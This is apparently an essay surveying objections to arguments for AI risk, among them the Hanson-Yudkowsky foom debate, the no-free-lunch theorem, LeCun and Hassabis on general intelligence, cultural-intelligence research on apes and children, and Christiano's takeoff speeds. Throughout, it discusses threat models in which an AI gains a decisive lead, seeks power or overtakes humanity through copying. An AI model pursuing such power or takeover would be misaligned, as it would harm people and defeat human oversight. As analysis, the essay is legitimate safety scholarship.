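Hanson's objection would still apply even if the brain had a single learning mechanism and no modules. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself quickly enough to dominate the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, and "foom" is their slang for such a takeoff.

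Hanson begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which thinks it has found a group of tools that can all help to improve one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Bursts of mutual improvement have happened many times, he says, but they usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

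Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He had the most powerful invention of the century, a detailed understanding of what it could do, a skilled team and a head start of many years. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. A useful tool takes a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

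Applied to minds, this becomes the claim that a mind is capable mainly because of how much it knows, rather than because of its architecture. Hanson titled a later chapter "I Heart Cyc", after a project that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge by hand so that a computer could reason with it. If the claim is right, a team with a much better architecture would still have to fill it with knowledge, which would give competitors time to copy the architecture.

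Hanson lists the conditions that decide how far ahead the best competitor gets. One is "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Another is how easily information leaks between competitors. The form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out every other form, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson thinks was mainly because information leaked more easily. He expects this to continue.

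Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list but thought two others mattered more: how differently the competitors are built, and how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. He thought these factors, together with cumulative advantage, explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers work but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own design would be improving the system that makes the improvements.

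The main question is how easily a good architecture can produce its own content. Yudkowsky presented his best evidence, from the board game Go, nine years later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Human knowledge of Go fills a huge archive of recorded games, and no beginner could reinvent it alone and then beat a professional. DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo on human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero used a simpler architecture and no human games, and within three days of playing against itself it was far better than any person.

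AlphaGo Zero's success is a serious problem for Hanson's view if other fields are like Go, but Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the program could generate as much experience as it needed. Nobody can learn this way which drugs are poisonous or how customers will respond to a new product. Hanson's view is much more convincing in fields where knowledge has to come from real-world observations that a computer can't speed up than in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check much of its work without real-world tests.

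Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an online forum with help from four chess masters. This shows that a crowd can be bad at pooling its talent during a single game. It is weaker evidence about the accumulation of insights that Hanson describes, because Kasparov had spent his life studying earlier players' discoveries.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

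François Chollet, the software engineer to whom Yudkowsky was replying, had gone further than Hanson. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that we know this "for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem. He added that an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus, and a human in the problem of being human.

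David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem in 1997. Put simply, if all possible problems count equally, no method of solving them does better on average than any other, including random guessing. Suppose someone flips a coin three times, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. A forecaster sees the first two flips and has to predict the third. If she always predicts a repeat of the second flip, she will be right for four of the eight sequences, the same number as if she always predicts a change. No other rule does better, because each pair of opening flips is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another.

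The theorem does prove that learning requires assumptions, and that a method that does well on some problems must do worse on others. But this doesn't show that people or machines are narrow in any way that matters, because the actual world does not contain all possible problems in equal numbers. Someone who thought it did would have to give even odds on the next flip of a coin that had come up heads a thousand times. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the theorem trivial and considers it a bad sign when anyone uses it to set limits on AI.

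Yudkowsky's answer is that we live in one structured world, and that some methods work across much more of it than others. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, an old rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias:

probability of heads on the next flip = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2), after M heads and N tails

The rule assumes nothing about which way the coin leans, so it gives even odds before any flips. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of one in six. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a probability of about two in three. With enough flips, its predictions can adjust to whatever bias the coin has.

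He then puts four predictors in order:

- A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
- A person can notice that a sequence goes heads, tails, tails, over and over, whereas Laplace's rule would settle on a one-in-three chance of heads every time.
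- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that gives more weight to sequences that short computer programs can generate, would eventually learn any pattern that a short enough program produces. No physical computer could run it.

Each predictor in the list is more general than the one before, in a sense that doesn't depend on a flattering view of humans. The added breadth has a drawback, but a surprisingly small one in any world where coins are sometimes biased. Forecasters are commonly scored in bits, adding log₂(1 ÷ p) for each flip, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a lower total is better. Always giving even odds scores exactly 1,000 bits over 1,000 flips. If the coin comes up heads 500 times, Laplace's rule scores about 5 bits more than that. If it comes up heads 730 times, Laplace's rule scores about 154 bits less.

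Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence avoids the theorem in a similar way, because it does not count all environments equally.

Chollet also doubted that a newborn human brain would survive for more than a few days in the body of an octopus, because the brain comes with fixed expectations about hands, a mouth and a pair of movable eyes. Yudkowsky concedes that the parts of the brain that control movement may be this narrow. But he would expect people to learn to operate an octopus-shaped robot from a console, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. He also notes that people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. They could do so because the Moon shares deep regularities with the Earth, such as the charge of an electron and the fact that past experience is a guide to the future. Everything, including people, would be helpless in a universe without such regularities.

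This seems to answer the theorem completely, but it is far from a proof that machines will become more general than people. The list of predictors doesn't show how hard it is to move from each one to the next, and the last one is impossible to build.

### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

Chollet took a more moderate position in 2019, when he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise. Priors are what is built into the system at the start, and experience is what it has seen since. Generalisation is harder when the situations a system must handle are less like those it learned from. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition,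 although they play equally well.

He no longer treated general intelligence as a mistaken idea. To measure a human-like form of it, he published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which assumes as little knowledge as possible beyond what people are born with. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

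Chollet's definition sensibly corrects the habit of judging machines by a single impressive skill, but it is a poor guide to danger. A company with enough money can make up for inefficient learning by supplying more data, and the resulting system could be extremely capable while scoring badly on his scale. Efficiency would matter most when the system met a situation it had not been trained for, where an inefficient learner might be easier to stop.

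### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public again in December 2025. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, told a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that human generality is an illusion. He said people are terrible at chess because they lack the memory and speed to search through the possible moves. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can. People find calculus hard and walking easy only because evolution prepared them for walking.

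Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said that a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models approximately meet this definition.

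Yudkowsky, who also believes in general intelligence, rejects that standard because an immortal mouse could meet it. Hassabis's other argument is better. He finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. A machine's victory over the world champion shows that people are not the best possible chess players, but that doesn't explain how a hunter-gatherer's brain could invent the game.

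LeCun set out his case more fully with three colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that plays much better is no longer difficult. They accept that people can learn a huge variety of things, but only within the range of tasks that evolution made important. They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain were roughly equivalent to a universal computer, people have finite time, memory and attention, and so can deal with only a minute fraction of all possible functions. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

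The point about blind spots is fair and would be hard to refute by listing human achievements. The point about functions is weaker, because nearly all possible functions are enormous tables of numbers without any pattern, which nobody will ever need to learn. It would be more useful to know what fraction of valuable problems people can learn to solve, but the paper gives no estimate.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, but their strongest argument is about resources and, unlike the theorem, concerns the real world. A system that spreads a fixed budget of energy over more tasks has less for each one, so a specialist should do better at its own task. They give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and say that nobody should expect the same AI to fold laundry equally well. The strength of this argument depends on how much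 the tasks have in common. Someone who learns algebra for physics does not have to learn it again for accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share a structure, but does harm when they compete for the same capacity.

The blog essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* accepts that such trade-offs exist but argues that they need not keep machines below the human level. It responds to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had compared an all-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many things but none of them very well. According to the essay, human brains have to do more than solve problems. They must also run on little energy, stay cool, fit through the birth canal and help people stay on good terms with their group. Neurons are also already near the size below which they would start to misfire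 at random. A machine could be free of most of these constraints, which would let its designers improve whichever abilities they wanted. It could therefore be subject to every trade-off and still be better than people at everything that matters for controlling the world.

The essay is less persuasive when it argues that trade-offs between mental abilities must be small because people who are good at one tend to be good at others. This pattern describes differences between people, and each person may still have to give up some of one ability to get more of another.

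Views about human generality are a poor guide to views about present machines. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, both LeCun and Hassabis doubted that large language models were a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it.

### What each objection would block

If Cosmides and Tooby are right, a few insights would not be enough to build a human-level machine. Engineers would have hundreds of mechanisms to reproduce, and AI might arrive much later than Soares's argument suggests. But this assumes that engineers would have to design each part themselves. Some large AI models already send different inputs to different specialised parts, and training, rather than a designer, determines what those parts specialise in. The many-module view does not affect the headroom, power and goals premises. Humans took over the planet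 with whatever kind of mind they have, so a machine with the same kind of mind could presumably be dangerous too.

Hanson's objection concerns how quickly AI would advance and how concentrated its power would be. If capability depends on thousands of small insights that leak between competitors, no single AI project is likely to get far enough ahead to impose its goals on everyone else. People would see trouble coming and have time to correct some of their mistakes. This would change the argument substantially, because both Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about a system with a decisive lead. But it would not make the goals of AI systems any better. The world could gradually fill with competing machines, none of them dominant and none with quite the same goals as people. Hanson himself observes that farmers displaced hunters without any single farm taking over the world.

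The no-free-lunch theorem rules out only a mind that is good at literally everything, and the argument for AI risk does not depend on such a mind. The argument about resources could be a somewhat stronger objection. If it is right, the most capable AI will be a collection of specialists, and people may find it easier to supervise a system that only predicts how proteins fold than one that does everything. But Goldfeder and colleagues want to build AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Designing AI systems is one of those tasks, so their goal is very close to the machine that Good described in 1965. Their example of Carlsen also supports the argument for AI risk, because the worse people are at chess by objective standards, the more room machines have to surpass them at other things.

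LeCun's reason for thinking such machines would be safe, which is unrelated to specialisation, is that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. Yudkowsky and Bostrom would agree that it does not, since the orthogonality thesis implies it, but they expect a machine to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. LeCun would have to answer that argument even if he is right that human intelligence is not general.

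## The case that accumulated culture explains human success

The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans outdo apes mainly because they learn from one another and accumulate knowledge. On this view, the main reason an engineer can build a dam and a chimpanzee can't is that the engineer has inherited several thousand years of other people's discoveries. The hypothesis extends Hanson's point about small insights, which concerned technology, to the whole species.

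The gap between chimpanzees and people is the standard example of how much a modest improvement in a brain can achieve. If accumulated culture produced most of that gap, the example is much weaker evidence about what a modest improvement in a machine would achieve.

### Henrich's feedback loop

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He imagines leaving fifty office workers and fifty capuchin monkeys in a remote African forest without equipment, and expects more of the monkeys to be alive two years later. The people have far larger brains, but they don't know which plants are safe, where to find water or how to make a bow.

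Henrich supports this with cases of explorers who faced the test in real life. In 1845, Sir John Franklin's expedition sailed into the Canadian Arctic with two well-equipped ships. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and all 129 men died in a region where the Netsilik Inuit had long raised families. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the same island and fared well, partly because he learned from the Netsilik how to make fur clothing and drive dog sleds.

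The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern, and the explorers eventually worked out how to gather and grind it. They didn't know that the Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that made it safer. Badly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and both men wasted away while eating large amounts of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

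These cases show that a few intelligent adults can't replace, in a year or two, what a community has learned over many generations. They are weaker evidence about why humans differ from apes, since the Netsilik and the Yandruwandha had human brains too, and someone had to discover the methods in the first place. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a more telling case. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members, and the survivors lost the ability to make kayaks and bows, even though their brains hadn't changed. They went without for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again.

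Henrich doesn't think brains are unimportant. His theory is a feedback loop:

1. A group has useful know-how, such as how to cook roots or track game.
2. People who are good at learning it have more surviving children, so natural selection favours brains that learn well from others.
3. Better learners preserve more know-how and add to it.
4. The larger stock makes learning still more valuable, and the loop continues.

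This loop is hard to start, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and a brain built for learning from others is of little use if the others know nothing worth learning. Henrich suggests that life on the ground helped our ancestors start it. It freed their hands, made it easier to find tools that others had dropped, and forced them into larger groups for protection from predators. Pair bonds gave children more relatives to learn from and more adults to feed them while they grew slowly. Henrich admits that this account of how the loop began is speculative. But if the loop is roughly right, culture helped to produce individual intelligence as well as adding to it, so it makes little sense to ask which one made humans successful.

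The timing of technology also supports his view. People with broadly modern anatomy have existed for about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. A modern brain was evidently not enough to produce advanced technology quickly. It may still have been necessary, since chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and produced nothing comparable.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

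In the best-known experimental test, Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from starting school, so formal teaching could not explain their results.

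Ten tasks concerned the physical world, including tracking a reward as someone moved it, choosing the larger of two quantities, and using a noise to find hidden food. Six concerned other minds, including copying a solution after a demonstration, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person had tried and failed to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that they would do better only on the social ones.

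| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (reading others' goals and attention) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

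The averages match the cultural prediction almost perfectly, but the individual tasks fit it less well. Much of the children's social lead over the chimpanzees comes from the social-learning task, which consisted of three trials. Without it, the lead falls from 38 points to 20. The tie on causality depends on a task that gave each subject a single chance to reach a reward with a stick, in which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children succeeded. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. That 17-point lead is nearly as large as the children's 20-point lead on communication and theory of mind together.

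Herrmann and colleagues noticed this pattern. They accept that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts are one kind. This possibility would be much closer to the generality premise. But they still think it plausible that the ability evolved for understanding people and was only later applied to objects.

The comparison also sets toddlers against apes that were mostly much older, and the chimpanzees' average age was ten. A two-year-old who equals a ten-year-old chimpanzee on physical problems may be well on the way to surpassing it, and the experiment can't show whether the child's later gains come from teaching or from a brain that is still growing. Being good with people is also evidently not enough to produce cumulative culture. According to the same paper, dogs outperform chimpanzees on the social tasks and do worse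 on the physical ones, but dogs have no cumulative culture.

Even so, children copied a demonstrated solution 86% of the time, compared with 10% for chimpanzees, and a species would need that skill to build on what earlier generations knew.

### The objection to a sudden takeoff

In the debate over AI, people usually compare chimpanzees with humans to support a forecast of sudden change. The two species have similar brains, but chimpanzees have almost no economic value and humans run the planet. So an AI might go from nearly useless to overwhelmingly powerful after a small improvement, with little warning.

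In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) replied that evolution did not select for usefulness. Selection tends to produce smooth progress in the traits it selects for, but other traits can change abruptly. Dog breeders who select for white coats will see steadily whiter coats, and may suddenly find that some of the puppies are deaf. Evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving descendants in a forest, and the ability to do science or build on others' inventions contributed little to that. When conditions changed and such abilities began to help human ancestors leave descendants, these ancestors improved quickly because much easy progress was still available.

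Developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects them to build moderately useful systems before overwhelmingly powerful ones. He ​expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a "slow" takeoff, though it would be faster than any growth in history. His argument is about how much warning people would have, not what goals the systems would have.

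*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates Christiano's reasoning into two claims: that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along, and that developers will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable. According to the essay, the first claim depends on whether some simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, evolution could have produced that change earlier under selection for culture, and Christiano's explanation works well. But if an ape's mind could not easily evolve to support culture, selecting for it throughout might have led to a very long period of little progress and then much the same jump.

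A defender of the short-path premise can also reply that if a few genetic changes made so many activities possible, there must be designs in which a small modification has very large effects. Developers who aim at usefulness will probably have more partial successes on the way to such a design than evolution did, but their aim doesn't guarantee that the last step will be small.

Language models provide a further argument for Christiano's side. Ancestral apes had little culture to learn from, so learning well brought little benefit, and because none of them learned well, little culture built up. Humans advanced quickly once they got past this obstacle, because their skill at learning and their stock of knowledge grew together. Developers train language models on an enormous written record from the beginning, so the models never face the same obstacle. This is a good reason to doubt that AI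 will repeat the human jump in the same way, but it assumes that people will go on producing nearly all new knowledge. Once AI systems produce a substantial share, their skill and the stock of knowledge could again grow together, this time starting from a written record that took humanity most of its history to produce.

### Steps that happen only once

The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, goes further and argues that the jump can't be repeated. He calls two differences between modern humans and chimpanzees "zero-to-one": symbolic language, which lets humans state and improve theories, and cumulative technology, in which each generation builds on the last one's tools. Going from no physics to modern physics is possible only once, and anyone who already predicts the motion of the planets accurately can only improve those predictions a little.

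Like Henrich, Vinding stresses how long humans existed before they developed advanced technology. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn what we know, so the leap was mostly cultural. He therefore considers it a mistake to attribute the leap to individual brains and then expect a comparable "brain innovation" in one machine to transform the world. He concludes that a sudden takeoff by a single AI is unlikely, but says this is no reason for complacency about AI risk.

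Vinding is right that the first theory of planetary motion was a bigger intellectual change than any later refinement, but power doesn't always depend on differences of that kind. Sixteenth-century Spaniards and the people of the Inca empire both had language and cumulative technology. Relatively small differences between them, together with disease and political division, were enough for the Spaniards to conquer the empire. Soares's evidence from technologically superior groups concerns such cases. A machine could be on the same side of both thresholds as humanity and still be far enough ahead to be dangerous.

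He also weakens his case slightly by saying that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. The usual evidence is a task in which numerals flash on a screen and the subject has to touch their former positions in order. After about 10,000 practice trials over a year, the chimpanzees performed within the human range with five numerals but fell behind with six, scoring 65% to the humans' 80%.

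### Sharing 0, 1 or 99% of knowledge

Yudkowsky had anticipated much of this objection in 2013, in an imaginary debate that changes sides several times. He begins by conceding a problem with his own evidence, which is that humans greatly outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. We can't credit better brains with whatever part of our ability to build nuclear weapons came from numbers or writing.

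The reply is that communication and intelligence depend on each other. Yudkowsky suggests that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between brains, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. The sceptic answers that the ability to accumulate knowledge may still be a threshold, and that the great human gains came from crossing it. If so, improving the brain after that point would not bring comparable gains.

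The debate then turns on how far across the threshold humans are. People pass on knowledge through speech, text and years of teaching. A population of AIs could copy whole skills and perhaps share thoughts, so humans might be only 1% of the way across. The sceptic's best response is that this 1% could be where most of the benefit lies. Yudkowsky imagines a constant population of a hundred million in which people share 0, 1 or 99% of what they learn. He gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces his results. Let each of N people make one discovery and also receive a share s of everyone else's. Then:

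knowledge available to each person = 1 + s × (N − 1)

| Population | Share received | Knowledge available to each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | about 99 million |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

In a population of a hundred million, going from no sharing to 1% multiplies each person's knowledge by a million, while going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only 99. A thousand people who share a little know more than any of a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything know far less than a hundred million who share 1%. If there are few AI systems and many humans, better communication alone won't put the AI systems ahead.

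As Yudkowsky says, such results depend on the details of the assumptions. The formula above describes sharing among people who are alive at the same time, but culture also has to pass from one generation to the next. Suppose that each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction r of what it knows. The stock of knowledge eventually settles at 1 ÷ (1 − r), which is 1 when r is 0, 1.01 when r is 1%, and 100 when r is 99%. In this version, the first 1% adds almost nothing, and nearly all the benefit comes from reducing the last losses.

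Human culture involves both processes, so neither formula settles the matter. But the generational formula helps answer Yudkowsky's question to the sceptic about why the printing press seemed to bring returns well above those of speech or writing, if speech had already taken humans over the threshold. Cutting the loss per generation from 10% to 1% would multiply the stock of knowledge by ten, even in a society that had been passing on most of what it knew for centuries.

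Yudkowsky is willing to believe that humans have crossed real thresholds, but not that such a young species is already 99% of the way over them or that no large thresholds remain. He considers a parallel argument about a threshold of generality weaker than the one about communication.

### Machines that copy what they learn

The table's least realistic assumption is that the number of AI systems is fixed at a thousand. A company that has trained one system can run as many copies as its computers allow. By the same formula, a million copies that share everything would match a hundred million people who share 1%, and a hundred million copies would have about a hundred times as much knowledge as those people.

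Yudkowsky lists the costs that copying would avoid. People spend many years in school before they can contribute to a science, and each newcomer repeats nearly the same work. Nobody can make a second Einstein. Scientists have to turn their thoughts into words, which their colleagues then have to turn back into thoughts. He applies this to the chess game in which Kasparov defeated a crowd: the crowd couldn't copy the skill of its best player into everyone else. (He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence.)

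Hanson usually challenges claims of this kind by asking why humans lack the supposed advantage. Here the answer is clearly that nobody can copy the connections from one brain to another, whereas copying a file is routine.

Copying an AI may add less than the formula implies, for two reasons. The formula counts each member's discovery as new, but copies of one system will tend to notice the same things and make the same mistakes, so a million copies might contribute far fewer than a million different discoveries. Science may also be hard to speed up by adding researchers of any kind. Yudkowsky himself thinks it scales very badly with the number of researchers, and that an extra decade helps much more than extra people. He mostly blames human institutions, but he accepts that if the reason is that each discovery has to wait for the one before, AIs running on more hardware would have much the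 same trouble.

The cultural account therefore changes the source of the danger more than it reduces it. On this account, one slightly cleverer machine is less likely to suddenly overpower everyone. But if humans came to dominate other species by sharing what they learned more effectively, a population of machines that shares much better than humans should be worrying for the same reason.

### Information capacity

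Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that evolution made humans special by increasing the brain's general capacity to process information, meaning how much it can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They reject the idea that social learning, language or any other single skill was responsible, and hold that social learning improved along with everything else.

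Their evidence includes tasks with little social content. In one, subjects had to learn that food was always under the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, and monkeys 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds 96. A specialised instinct is a poor explanation for this gap, because evolution can't have prepared anyone for arbitrary objects like wooden blocks. People also memorise images much faster. They can learn more than 2,500 new ones in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

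Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how more capacity could produce a new kind of ability. A learner must hold four items in mind to see the repetition in the sequence ABAB, because neither AB nor ABA reveals it. They tested this with a computer model that looks for the shortest rule to generate a sequence. For sequences shorter than four or five items, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise the sequence. With slightly more memory, the model began to find rules it could extend to new cases. Analogies and nested sentences also require at least four items, which may be why a modest increase in memory made so many human skills possible at once.

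Their theory explains the social-learning result differently. Someone learning from a demonstration has to follow at another person's pace and cannot choose when to stop or repeat a step. Copying therefore demands more capacity than practising alone, and a chimpanzee could fail at it for lack of capacity rather than for lack of a special social instinct. The physical tasks of Herrmann and colleagues are harder to explain, because greater capacity should have given the children an advantage there too. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that apes can match anything a child does until about the age of three. That would explain the tie, but it also means that the experiment tested the children just before the predicted difference was due to appear.

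A more general weakness, which they acknowledge, is that capacity is hard to measure separately from performance. If researchers infer a species' capacity from its performance on memory and learning tasks, using that capacity to explain the same performance is circular. Their proposed biological basis, the density of neurons in the cortex, avoids this problem because researchers can count neurons without giving an animal any test.

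If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the early arguments for AI risk regain some of the support they lost to the cultural account, because a purely quantitative change in individual minds would have produced new kinds of abilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* connects this to AI, where larger systems often perform dramatically better. But the threshold in Cantlon and Piantadosi's model is four or five items, which people have already crossed. The model gives no reason to expect a similar threshold above the human level, so the dispute about one-time gains also applies to their theory.

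They also give culture a role. They believe that greater capacity began a cycle in which people made cultural advances that extended their capacity further. Writing, for example, let people store information outside their heads. Their theory and Henrich's loop are compatible if selection for better social learning worked mainly by improving memory.

### Telling smarter individuals from better sharing

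Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses culture to argue against a sudden stage at which an AI's capabilities generalise widely while its alignment does not. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* responds that a trait that separates modern humans from apes need not have caused humans' rise. Chihuahuas are much more docile than wolves, but it doesn't follow that their ancestors succeeded because they were unusually docile. Children's remarkable talent for copying could likewise be a result of humans having lived with culture for a very long time.

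The most direct test is to give an ape a human upbringing. In one study that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, a child and a bonobo had similar exposure to spoken language and a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. When both were two, researchers followed them for nine months. The average length of the child's utterances rose from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he could produce, including differences in word order, but had trouble with requests that named two objects at once. So access to culture isn't enough without a brain that can absorb it. With only two subjects, the study can't show whether the bonobo lacked general capacity or something specific to learning from people.

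An experiment could separate those possibilities by teaching both species the same task in two ways, through solitary practice and through demonstration. If humans are mainly better at sharing knowledge, their advantage should be small when they practise alone and very large when they watch a demonstration. If they are individually smarter, their advantage should be large in both conditions. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that researchers rarely make this comparison between species. The odd-one-out results suggest that humans are individually smarter, but the children in those studies could already talk and may have used words such as "different" to remember the rule. Chimpanzees also find relational problems easier once they have learned symbols for "same" and "different", so some of the children's advantage could be cultural even when they worked alone.

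Experiments on AI systems could be cleaner, because developers can change one factor at a time. They can keep the model fixed and vary how many copies work together and how much the copies share, or keep the sharing fixed and use a more capable model. If more sharing brings the larger gain, a developer who tests one copy at a time could seriously underestimate what a large group of copies can do.

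## Later versions of the argument that assume less about intelligence

From about 2018, several people who took AI risk seriously tried to rebuild the argument for it without relying on a theory of the human mind. They still concluded that advanced AI endangers humanity, but based this more on what developers are likely to build than on what made humans special. If the argument works without such a theory, much of the dispute over modules, small insights and culture no longer matters.

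### Garfinkel's complaints

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, told a conference of effective altruists (people who try to do good as effectively as possible) that the published case for AI catastrophe was thin. It consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, nearly all of it predated the rise of deep learning, and it relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimisation power and general intelligence. He still thought that work on AI safety and governance was more promising than most alternatives. He made similar points at greater length in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

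His most specific objection is to the order of events in the standard story, in which a single system becomes far more capable than anything else in existence, its owner types in a simple goal, and the system pursues that goal literally. Machine-learning researchers more or less do the reverse. They start with a goal or a source of feedback, and the system becomes more capable under that feedback. If training produces capabilities and goals together, there is never a fully capable system that still lacks a goal. The orthogonality thesis, which is only about which minds are possible, is then a poor guide to what training will produce. Similarly, the fact that most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's parts can't fly doesn't show that aeroplanes are unsafe. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to a "switcheroo" of this kind, in which a modest claim about possibility is replaced by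 a stronger one about what AI will probably be like.

Garfinkel also pointed out that machines learn to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can state precisely how to do either, so human preferences may not be unusually hard to learn. This objection is less damaging, because Soares had already granted that a capable system would understand what people want, but doubted that it would act on that understanding.

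The talk ended with a warning about "justification drift". A community that stays just as interested in AI while its reasons keep changing may be rationalising, and the later versions of the argument are open to that suspicion.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a sharper charge, that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and is invalid as a result. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it roughly as follows:

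1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

They argue that premise 1 requires general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, so it has the same kind of intelligence as people, but more of it. Premise 2 requires only instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find effective means to a given end. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but that the two don't jointly support the conclusion because those senses differ.

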